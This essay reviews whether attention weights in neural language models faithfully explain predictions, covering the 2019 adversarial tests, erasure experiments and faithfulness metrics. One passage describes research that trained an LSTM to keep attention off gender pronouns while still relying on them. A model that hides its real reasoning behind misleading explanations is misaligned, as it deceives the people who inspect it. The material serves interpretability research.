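# Do findings about attention weights as explanations hold across tasks, multiple documents and languages?

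## What are attention weights, and what would make them an explanation?

Attention is a component of neural networks that process language. It combines a list of vectors, usually one for each word of a text, into a single vector by taking a weighted average. The weights in that average are the attention weights. They are never negative, they sum to one, and the network computes new ones for every input.

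Each attention weight belongs to a position in the text, so it is easy to print the text with the heavily weighted words shaded. Such a heat map seems to show why the model gave its output. If a model classifies a film review as negative and the word "waste" is dark, "waste" appears to be the reason. In 2019 several researchers tested this interpretation, largely by changing the weights of trained models and observing the output, and came to doubt it. Most of that work was on classifying English text. Whether the doubts also apply to models that answer questions, translate, draw on several documents or work in other languages depends on what the weights do inside a model and on what one expects of an explanation.

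### From words to a prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) used a then-standard model in *Attention is not Explanation*. It first replaces each word with an embedding, a vector of numbers that is the same wherever the word occurs. An encoder then reads the sequence of embeddings. In the main experiments, the encoder was a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads the text once from left to right and once from right to left. Together, the two passes give each position $i$ a hidden state $h_i$, a vector that describes the word in its context. The hidden state for "good" can therefore differ between "a good film" and "not a good film".

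The attention layer gives each hidden state a score and turns the scores into weights. For a task with a single input text of $T$ words, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, write these two steps as

$$u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^\top c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(u_j^\top c)}$$

Here $u_i^\top c$ is the score of position $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight. The second formula is the softmax function: the exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Training sets the matrix $W$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$, which then stay the same for every text. The last two steps are the weighted sum and the output layer:

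$$h_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

where $\theta$ holds the output layer's parameters and $\sigma$ turns its result into probabilities, one for each possible label.

When the task has a second text, that text enters the score. The model encodes it separately, summarises it in a vector $q$ called the query, and computes

$$u_i = \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q)$$

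with the softmax and the weighted sum as before. The same passage now receives different weights under different questions. With one text there is no such variation, because $c$ never changes. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, describe it as a fixed query that asks every text for its most informative word.

These formulas are the "additive" form of attention. A common alternative, the scaled dot product, multiplies each hidden state with the query and divides by the square root of the vector length. Jain and Wallace found that the choice made little difference to their results. Transformers, the networks behind current large language models, stack many layers of dot-product attention in which the queries come from the text itself. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) still applies the older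 design to game reviews and credits the attention layer with making the model easier to interpret.

The weight $\alpha_i$ applies to a hidden state, but the heat map shades the word at that position. In "it was a waste", the hidden state at "was" may carry much of the encoder's information about "waste", so dark shading on "was" doesn't necessarily mean that word mattered. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing is a main reason attention weights can fail as explanations.

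### One text, two texts, several documents

Classification is the simplest task in the debate. For example, a model reads "A dull film with one good scene" and outputs "negative". Vashishth and colleagues call this a single-sequence task, meaning the input is one text.

Natural language inference (NLI) is a pair-sequence task, meaning that the model takes two texts as input. Given the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and the hypothesis "The man is asleep", the model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The correct answer here is "contradicts". In Jain and Wallace's version, the attention weights are over the words of the premise, and the hypothesis supplies the query. Question answering is also a pair-sequence task. For example, the passage might be "Mary went to the kitchen. John went to the garden" and the question "Where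 is Mary?", with the weights over the words of the passage. Some questions require combining two or three supporting sentences, which makes them harder but doesn't add another document.

In a multi-document task, the evidence is in separate sources. To check the claim "The bridge opened before the railway", a model may need one page with the date of the bridge and another with the date of the railway. FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against a collection of texts, contains similar problems. In translation and other text generation, the model produces its output word by word and computes a new set of attention weights for each word.

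### Convincing people and describing the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is whether people find it convincing, and its faithfulness, which is whether it reflects what actually produced the model's output. To show the danger of confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's real grounds.

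Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human readers cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether a heat map matched the model's workings would not need the heat map. Better performance by users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the cases with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

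More recent evidence supports this separation. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral models on an NLI dataset in which people had marked the words that justified each label. Agreement with those marks did not correlate with measured faithfulness (the correlation was below 0.04 in every case, where 1 would be perfect).

How much the 2019 findings matter therefore depends on which property we want. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that attention offers "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". If plausibility is enough, it is no objection that other weights can give the same prediction, and the right test is to ask people whether the explanation is convincing. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the objection is fair for anyone who wants to know whether high weights on certain words led the model to its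 prediction.

Testing faithfulness is awkward because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and hold the explanation up against it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests lean on one of three assumptions, and each has a counterpart in the attention debate:

- *Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.* An explanation method then fails if it gives two such models different explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test belongs here: they trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while producing different attention weights.
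- *On similar inputs, a model that gives similar outputs has reasoned similarly.* Jain and Wallace relied on this when they took one input at a time and searched for different weights that left the output almost unchanged.
- *Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.* This licenses tests that delete words and measure the effect.

None of these assumptions is secure. Two models could reach the same answers by different routes, and their different weights might faithfully reflect that difference. In "not good", the words do not contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that the assumptions are true, and they add that any explanation simplifies, so a determined search will always find some input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and they allow that it may be faithful enough for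 film reviews but not for question answering. The field has not agreed on how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, since different tests capture different aspects of it and their results vary with task and model.

### Measuring a change

An experiment that alters attention weights needs to know how far the output moved and how far the weights moved. For outputs, both sides of the 2019 exchange used total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities:

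$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |\hat{y}_{1k} - \hat{y}_{2k}|$$

TVD runs from 0 to 1. With two labels, it is the change in the probability of either one, so a move from 0.80 to 0.77 is a TVD of 0.03. With more labels, small shifts can add up, so Jain and Wallace counted an output as unchanged up to a TVD of 0.01 in classification but up to 0.05 in question answering. Their standard for "same prediction" is therefore looser in question answering, which matters for any comparison between the two tasks.

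For the weights they used Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each of two distributions with their average $\bar{\alpha}$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

JSD is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no position has weight in both.

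Claims about attention often concern only how the weights rank the words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, read a heat map as a ranking in which a word with a higher weight is supposed to matter more. Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, compares two rankings. It is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. The measure counts every pair equally, so in a long text the arbitrary order of hundreds of irrelevant words can outweigh agreement about the few that matter. Jain and Wallace concede this, but answer that other importance measures, which should suffer from the same noise, agreed with one another considerably better than with attention.

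Deletion gives a more direct check. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven English datasets for testing explanations, proposed two scores. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label $j$ on the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

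Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the top words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top words are kept. A good explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. A negative value means the model became more confident after losing part of its input. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, and report the same scores for a random ranking as a baseline.

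Their film-review results show why agreement with people and faithfulness need separate scores. Attention weights scored 0.417 out of 1 for matching the words that human annotators had marked, against 0.280 for LIME, a method that estimates importance by perturbing the input many times. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ranking.

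Erasure also has a weakness, because a text with its key words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The drop in probability may then reflect the damage to the text as much as the loss of evidence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires importance scores to predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance and allows only the kinds of intervention that the model's training covered. Serrano and Smith (2019) took a milder precaution. They erased hidden states at the attention layer instead of changing the text, and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one so that the average would not shrink towards zero.

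### When weights can trade places

Sun and Lu rearrange the formula for a two-label classifier to show that the output depends on each token (a word or piece of a word) only through a single number. Multiplying the token's hidden state by the output layer's parameters gives this number, $s_i$, which is positive if the token pushes the output towards one label and negative if it pushes it towards the other. The model's output before conversion to a probability is the attention-weighted sum of these numbers, $\sum_i \alpha_i s_i$.

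| Token values | Attention weights | Weighted sum | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, −1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 2, 2, −1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 2, 0, −1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 2, 0, −1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the first two rows, swapping the weights of the first two tokens does not change the output. But the JSD between the two sets of weights is about 0.25, and the swap reverses the ranking of the three tokens ($\tau = -1$), so a reader would draw opposite conclusions from the two heat maps. In the last two rows, the second token carries no evidence, and the same swap reduces the weighted sum from 1.2 to 0, which gives a TVD of 0.27 between the outputs.

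Redundant evidence makes the weights exchangeable. With values of 2, 2 and −1, any weights that leave 0.2 on the third token give 1.4, so the first token's weight can be anywhere between 0 and 0.8. With values of 2, 0 and −1, other weights also reproduce the output exactly, but the first token's weight must stay between 0.60 and 0.73. Some alternative exists whenever a text has more positions than the model has labels, because the output then places too few constraints on the weights to determine them. The average film review in Jain and Wallace's data has 179 tokens and the model outputs one number, and Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that a search found alternatives there. A third label, as in NLI, removes only one more degree of freedom. Different weights that give the same output should therefore exist for almost any task. How much they can differ is an empirical question that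 depends on how the evidence is spread across the text.

Real texts are often redundant. Serrano and Smith give the example of a question about sport in which any one of several sentences would be enough to classify it by topic. In the passage about Mary and John, however, Mary's location appears in only one sentence.

Deleting tokens leads to a different conclusion about the first row of the table. Suppose that the model rescales the remaining weights when a token is deleted. Deleting the first token then lowers the probability by 0.30, deleting the third raises it by 0.08, and deleting the second lowers it by 0.01. The sizes of these effects follow the same order as the tokens' original weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. So the weights can rank the tokens correctly for the model as it stands, even though a swap would have left the output unchanged. The search for alternatives tests whether the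 output required these weights, whereas erasure tests whether the weights predict what the trained model does without a word. Redundancy also affects erasure, because another token can partly compensate for the deleted one. In the third row, where no other token compensates for the first, deleting it lowers the probability by 0.43 instead of 0.30.

### What "transfer" could mean

Wiegreffe and Pinter raised the question of how far the findings reach. Their experiments used six English datasets with two labels each. They closed by listing remaining work: other tasks "such as sequence modeling and multi-document analysis (NLI, QA)", languages other than English, and an evaluation with human readers.

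In the 2019 plan, "multi-document analysis" includes NLI and question answering, apparently because those tasks have more than one input text. But a hypothesis or a question is something to judge or answer, and it contributes no evidence. Today the phrase normally refers to work with several separate documents, such as search results or a patient's successive hospital records. A result on premise and hypothesis pairs therefore fulfils the plan as written, but doesn't show whether a finding holds for multi-document analysis in the current sense.

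At least four things can change between the original experiments and a new setting. A different task may add a query or concentrate the evidence in one place. More documents can bring back the redundancy, since two sources often report the same fact. If the two tokens worth 2 in the example are in different documents, the swap credits the answer to a different source. A different language changes what a position represents, because languages differ in how much information they put in a word and software differs in how it splits words. The type of model can also change. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the debate as unresolved and as based largely on encoder models used for classification, which differ from the systems that now generate most machine-written text.

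Studies seldom change only one of these at a time. An experiment on Chinese question answering with a transformer differs from the 2019 setting in three ways, so a different result can't be attributed to any one of them. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the debate and found that most contributions used one or two tasks that the researchers chose, with different architectures around the attention layer. Jain and Wallace came closer than most to a controlled comparison because they ran the same recurrent encoder on English classification, inference and question answering.

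## What did the adversarial tests of 2019 show, and on which data?

Jain and Wallace trained models on ten English datasets that differ widely in task and length:

| Data | Task | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | Classification: positive or negative sentence from a film review | 19 |
| Tweets | Classification: mentions a drug's side effects or not | 20 |
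| AG News | Classification: world or business news | 36 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Classification: baseball or hockey | 115 |
| IMDb | Classification: positive or negative film review | 179 |
| Hospital discharge notes | Classification: diabetes or not | 1,858 |
| Hospital discharge notes | Classification: acute or chronic anemia | 2,188 |
| SNLI | Natural language inference | 14 |
| bAbI | Question answering with one, two or three supporting sentences | 8, 67 and 421 |
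| CNN | Question answering on a news article | 761 |

Later authors have tended to describe these tests as narrower than they were. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, wrote that earlier studies were "all restricted to classification tasks". They were drawing a contrast with translation, and Jain and Wallace did leave out tasks in which the model writes a sequence. But Jain and Wallace covered inference and question answering. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, credits Vashishth and colleagues with the point that the 2019 papers each tested a single type of task. Vashishth and colleagues actually wrote that the conclusions rested "mostly" on text classification, which is accurate. Some texts were also much longer than a sentence, although the term "single-sequence task" might suggest otherwise. The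 hospital notes averaged about 2,000 tokens.

Serrano and Smith tested only classification, but with more labels. Their models chose among five ratings for Amazon and Yelp reviews, ten ratings for a different collection of IMDb reviews, and ten topics for questions from Yahoo Answers. Average text length ranged from 73 to 395 words across the datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply used the narrowest data. Its six datasets are the classification sets in the table except the tweets, some of which were no longer available. They ran all four of their tests, including the strictest adversary of that year, on these datasets.

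### Agreement with other measures of importance

If attention weights show which words matter, they should rank words much as other measures of importance do. Jain and Wallace compared them with two such measures, the gradient and the leave-one-out score. The gradient is how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the input at one word. They computed it with the attention weights held fixed, so it measures how much a word matters given the attention it received. The leave-one-out score is the TVD between the output on the full text and the output with one word deleted. For every test text, they calculated Kendall's $\tau$ between the attention weights and each measure.

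The table gives the averages for classification. A range means that the two labels gave different averages.

| Data | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | No mixing of words, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
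| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

A $\tau$ of 0.4 means two rankings agree on about 70 per cent of word pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the last column, Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, without using its neighbours. On the sentiment data, the correlation rose from about 0.4 to between 0.65 and 0.7. Both models used the same type of attention layer, so the encoder must account for much of the difference.

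In the LSTM, attention weights correlated weakly with gradients, but the correlation was statistically significant for almost every IMDb review and about 59 per cent of SST sentences. The difference comes largely from length, since a long review has enough word pairs to reveal a weak correlation and a 19-token sentence often doesn't.

The weak correlations may partly come from the many unimportant words in each text. Neely and Schouten (2020) tested this on SST and IMDb in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*. Their reproduction of the original experiment gave even lower gradient correlations, from 0.19 to 0.32. They then replaced the softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero, and compared the rankings only over words with a non-zero weight. For additive attention, the average correlations with the two measures were then between 0.72 and 0.91. A reader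 who looks only at the few darkest words in a heat map may therefore learn more than the full rankings suggest. But the correlations were much lower for scaled dot-product attention, where the gradient correlations on SST were 0.26 for negative sentences and 0.03 for positive ones. The models trained with sparsemax also differ from the ones that Jain and Wallace tested.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing and criticized other parts of the work. But it is still uncertain whether correlation is a good test. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as the truth about importance, and they admitted that nobody can say how high a correlation should be. According to Chaszczewicz, Neely and others later rejected agreement between methods as a test because it assumes that one of the methods is nearly ideal.

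### Shuffled weights and the per-instance adversary

In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace asked whether the model would have predicted something different if it had attended to different words. This required no second measure of importance. For each text, they kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times, ran the output layer after each shuffle, and took the median total variation distance (TVD) from the original output.

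One of their examples is an IMDb review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with heavy attention on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Results were similar for many other texts, including some where a single word received a large share of the attention. This is probably because the LSTM had already spread the information about sentiment across many hidden states, so it made little difference which of them the weights favored.

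A random shuffle might miss the most damaging alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them directly. Their per-instance adversary takes one text with attention weights $\hat\alpha$ and looks for $k$ other sets of weights that solve

$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)})$$

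$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(x, \alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat y(x, \hat\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

The first sum rewards distance from the original weights, and the second rewards distance among the alternatives, so that the search doesn't return the same answer $k$ times. The constraint keeps the output within the tolerance described earlier ($\varepsilon$ is 0.01 for classification, 0.05 for question answering). During the search, Jain and Wallace replaced this strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding the tolerance. Afterwards they discarded any alternative that still exceeded the tolerance and recorded the largest JSD among the rest.

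For many texts this JSD came close to its maximum of 0.69, so the original and alternative weights barely overlapped. In the review about wasted time, the adversary moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. The JSD fell slightly as the largest weight grew, which means that sharply peaked attention was only slightly more resistant to such changes.

Jain and Wallace regarded notes from patients with diabetes as an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the predictions a lot, and the adversary found only alternatives with a low JSD. They suspect that a few words in such a note reveal the diagnosis, and that the predicted probability drops sharply when the weights move off them. For notes from patients without diabetes, the adversary again found very different weights. This fits the arithmetic of redundancy in the previous section. The exception is also the kind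 of case for which people want explanations, since a doctor who reads a heat map wants to find the passage that mentions the disease.

### Erasing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, regardless of what the encoder had done to the words. Some of their models were "flat", with one attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer that combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector and a second that weights the sentences. They tested only the last attention layer, so in the hierarchical models each weight they tested belongs to a whole sentence.

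They first erased single items, comparing the effect of erasing the item with the highest weight in each text to the effect of erasing a random one. The top item nearly always had the larger effect, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were almost equal. But even when the top item's weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, the two erasures often had almost the same effect on the output.

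Usually, neither erasing the most heavily weighted sentence nor erasing a random one changed the predicted label. In the hierarchical model with a recurrent encoder, the label stayed the same under both erasures in 89.6 per cent of the Yahoo texts, 84.2 per cent of the IMDb reviews, 87.1 per cent of the Amazon reviews and 87.7 per cent of the Yelp reviews. In 8.7 per cent of the Yahoo texts, the label changed only when the top sentence was erased, and in 1.3 per cent it changed only when the random one was. The weights therefore contain some information, but the label seldom depended on the most heavily weighted sentence.

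Serrano and Smith next erased items from the top of the ranking down until the label changed. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures, because the decision should depend most on the top items. They could not try every subset to find the smallest one that changes a decision, so they compared attention with three other rankings: a random order, the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and the product of that gradient and the weight.

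Erasing items in order of attention usually flipped a model's decision with fewer erasures than random order, but with more than gradient order. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, gradient order gave a smaller decision-flipping set than attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which gradient order needed fewer erasures outnumbered those on which attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. However, the appendix shows that in 14 of the 24 models, erasing attention's top item flipped the decision at least somewhat more often than erasing the gradient's top item. Attention is therefore fairly good at identifying one important item but worse at identifying the whole set behind a decision.

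For the flat recurrent models, even the better rankings often required removing a large share of the text, which could mean hundreds of tokens. An explanation that long would not help a reader much, even if it were correct.

The choice of encoder affected these results, as it had for Jain and Wallace. In flat models, decisions flipped much sooner than with recurrent encoders when the encoder mixed each word only with its two nearest neighbours on either side. They flipped even sooner in models with no encoder, where attention generally did at least as well as the gradient. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence across the text.

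### What Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to

Training adjusts the attention layer together with the encoder and the output layer, so the attention weights depend on the other two layers. Jain and Wallace broke this dependence by inserting their own weights, chosen separately for each text, so there may be no attention layer that would produce all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore argue that the experiment finds alternative weights but not an alternative model. Pruthi and colleagues add that nobody would rely on the adversarial weights as an explanation, since the model never produces them. Jain and Wallace had already conceded that these weights might be unlikely under the model's attention layer.

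Pruthi and colleagues extend the complaint to Serrano and Smith, who also altered weights after training, and so do Neely and Schouten. The complaint seems weaker there, because Serrano and Smith removed items to measure what those items contributed and never offered the altered weights as a rival explanation. That is a legitimate use of weights the model would not produce, although erasure has problems of its own.

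Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that the adversarial test lacked a baseline. If training the same network twice produces different attention weights, a large distance between the original and adversarial weights is less surprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter summarized their position in their conference slides as three requirements for faithful attention. Attention must be necessary for the model to perform well, the weights must be hard to manipulate, and they must remain useful outside the network that produced them. Their four tests check these requirements.

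### Does the model need attention, and how much does it vary anyway?

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether a task needs attention by training the same LSTM with every attention weight fixed at the same value. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 with learned weights to 0.706 with uniform ones. It fell from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia, from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, and only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News.

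Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a model performs as well with uniform attention weights, scrambling its weights adversarially reveals little about attention. They therefore dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups but kept SST as borderline. Treating SST and 20 Newsgroups differently is hard to defend on the scores alone, since uniform weights lower the score by 0.009 on SST and 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups. But the general point weakens part of the original evidence, including the very low correlations on 20 Newsgroups.

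To supply the missing baseline, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the standard model eight times from different random starting values and compared the attention weights. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied widely between runs on diabetes notes with a negative label. Jain and Wallace's adversary had also found very different weights for these notes, but that result looks less impressive given that ordinary retraining produces similarly large differences.

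This does not obviously support attention as an explanation, though. If two models from separate training runs, with no adversary involved, agree that a patient does not have diabetes but highlight different words, a doctor has little reason to trust either heat map. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge in the slides that attention might be a bad explanation if trained models can vary their weights while making similar predictions. A negative label may be a special case, because the absence of a disease leaves no particular word to attend to.

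### Can the weights guide a simpler network?

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the LSTM's attention weights to a much simpler network. It processes each word separately, then averages the results using fixed weights that the researchers supply. If the weights mark informative words, they should help a network that cannot use context. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

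| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model-consistent adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDb, the LSTM's weights raised its score to 0.905, level with the full LSTM. This result would be hard to explain if the weights were arbitrary, and it is the best evidence from 2019 that ordinary training puts attention on words that matter.

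The last row uses weights from the adversary described below, a second LSTM that copies the first one's predictions with different attention. On SST and IMDb, those weights were worse than no guidance. Anemia is the exception, with 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the Anemia data, where positive notes outnumber negative ones and a handful of words tend to identify the positive ones, so an adversary can't easily replace the helpful weights. They also note that this adversary stayed closer to the original weights than the others did.

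They take the low scores as evidence that adversarial weights are not equally good explanations, but the scores could have another cause. The second LSTM may attend to "was" because the hidden state there carries the information in "waste". Its weights would then be a poor guide for a network that receives only the word "was", even though they would correctly describe where the LSTM gets its evidence.

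Pruthi and colleagues showed that LSTMs do move information in this way. They trained one to classify biographies by the person's gender while keeping its attention off the pronouns, which were the only basis for the labels. This training cut the pronouns' share of attention from about 97 per cent to practically none, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. When the researchers then set the remaining weights on the pronouns to exactly zero, the model still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly. The accuracy of a model without an encoder fell to about 50 per cent, because it couldn't carry the information to other positions. The guide test therefore shows whether weights mark informative words, but not whether they are faithful to the particular network that computed them.

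### An adversary that is itself a model

The fourth test answers the complaint that nobody had produced an adversarial model. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the trained base model $b$ and trained a second network $a$ of the same design, with its own encoder and attention layer, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

summed over the training texts. The first term punishes the new model for predicting differently from the old one, and the second rewards it for attending differently. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Since a single set of parameters has to work for every text, the adversary can't invent a new trick for each review. This is the model-consistent adversary.

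Adversarial training produced models that performed about as well as the base model with substantially different attention weights. On IMDb, the best adversary with an average JSD of at least 0.4 reached an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the base model, with a TVD of 0.014 and a JSD of 0.405. On the other datasets, the corresponding adversaries also matched the base model's F1 to within about 0.01, with JSDs between 0.409 and 0.514. For comparison, the swap that reversed a three-token ranking in the previous section had a JSD of about 0.25.

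By raising $\lambda$ step by step, Wiegreffe and Pinter traced how much change in the predictions each increase in distance costs. These are some of their results:

| Data | $\lambda$ | JSD | TVD | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| IMDb | 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| IMDb | 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
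| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
| Diabetes | 0.005 | 0.693 | 0.067 | 0.645 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the second model only has to copy the first model's predictions, but on IMDb its predictions still differ from them by 0.011. Increasing the JSD between the two models' attention to 0.405 adds only 0.003 to that difference. Increasing it further to 0.691 adds another 0.024.

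On a graph with JSD along the bottom and TVD up the side, such a curve is convex, staying nearly flat before it climbs. A concave curve would climb at once, meaning that even a modest shift of attention changes the predictions. Before giving their verdict, Wiegreffe and Pinter stated that a convex curve supports the claim that attention is not explanation and a concave one opposes it. Most of their curves were convex.

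So part of Jain and Wallace's claim holds in the stricter test. The main objection to the per-instance adversary was that no model had computed its weights. In the new test, a model computes them for texts it has not seen in training, and it classifies as well as the original. Someone who knew only the predictions could not tell which of the two heat maps to believe. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this, and say that anyone who looks to attention for the one faithful explanation of a prediction should be cautious.

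The effect was smaller with trained adversaries than with the per-instance search, which found larger distances between attention distributions with less change in predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the impression that search gave "a considerable exaggeration". In one of their examples, a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the per-instance adversary put all the attention on one arbitrary token, whereas the trained adversary left more than a tenth of the weight on each of several tokens. Near the maximum distance, the trained adversaries also began to fail at the task. On the diabetes data, F1 dropped to 0.645, below the 0.706 of a model with uniform weights.

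The curves differ between datasets as well. On SST, the adversary's attention could be moved almost without limit with little change in its predictions, which is unsurprising for a task that hardly needs attention. For positive diabetes cases, the curve was nearly concave. Two quite different adversaries were therefore less effective on the same notes, which suggests that Jain and Wallace's exception is a real property of the task.

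The choice of adversaries in the guide test complicates the argument that adversarial models exist but have worse weights. They all used $\lambda = 0.001$, while the best-performing adversaries used smaller values. On IMDb, the weights that scored only 0.700 as guides came from a model with a JSD of 0.615, while the headline adversary had a JSD of 0.405. On diabetes, the F1 of the model that supplied the guide weights had fallen to 0.690, so it was no longer a good copy. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not report how the milder, better-performing adversaries would do as guides.

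### How others read the result

In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) wrote that very different attention weights can be found but are not necessarily as common as others had claimed. They added that how well attention works as a faithful explanation depends on the task and dataset, and warned against general verdicts on attention. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

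*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) partly reconciles the two sides of the 2019 debate. It isolates the "efficient" part of the attention weights, which is the part that affects the output, and compares original weights with adversarial ones from that debate. Where the adversarial weights gave predictions close to the originals, the efficient parts were close too. Much of the difference between two heat maps may therefore lie in a part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. This supports using the efficient part as an explanation, but ordinary heat maps show the raw weights.

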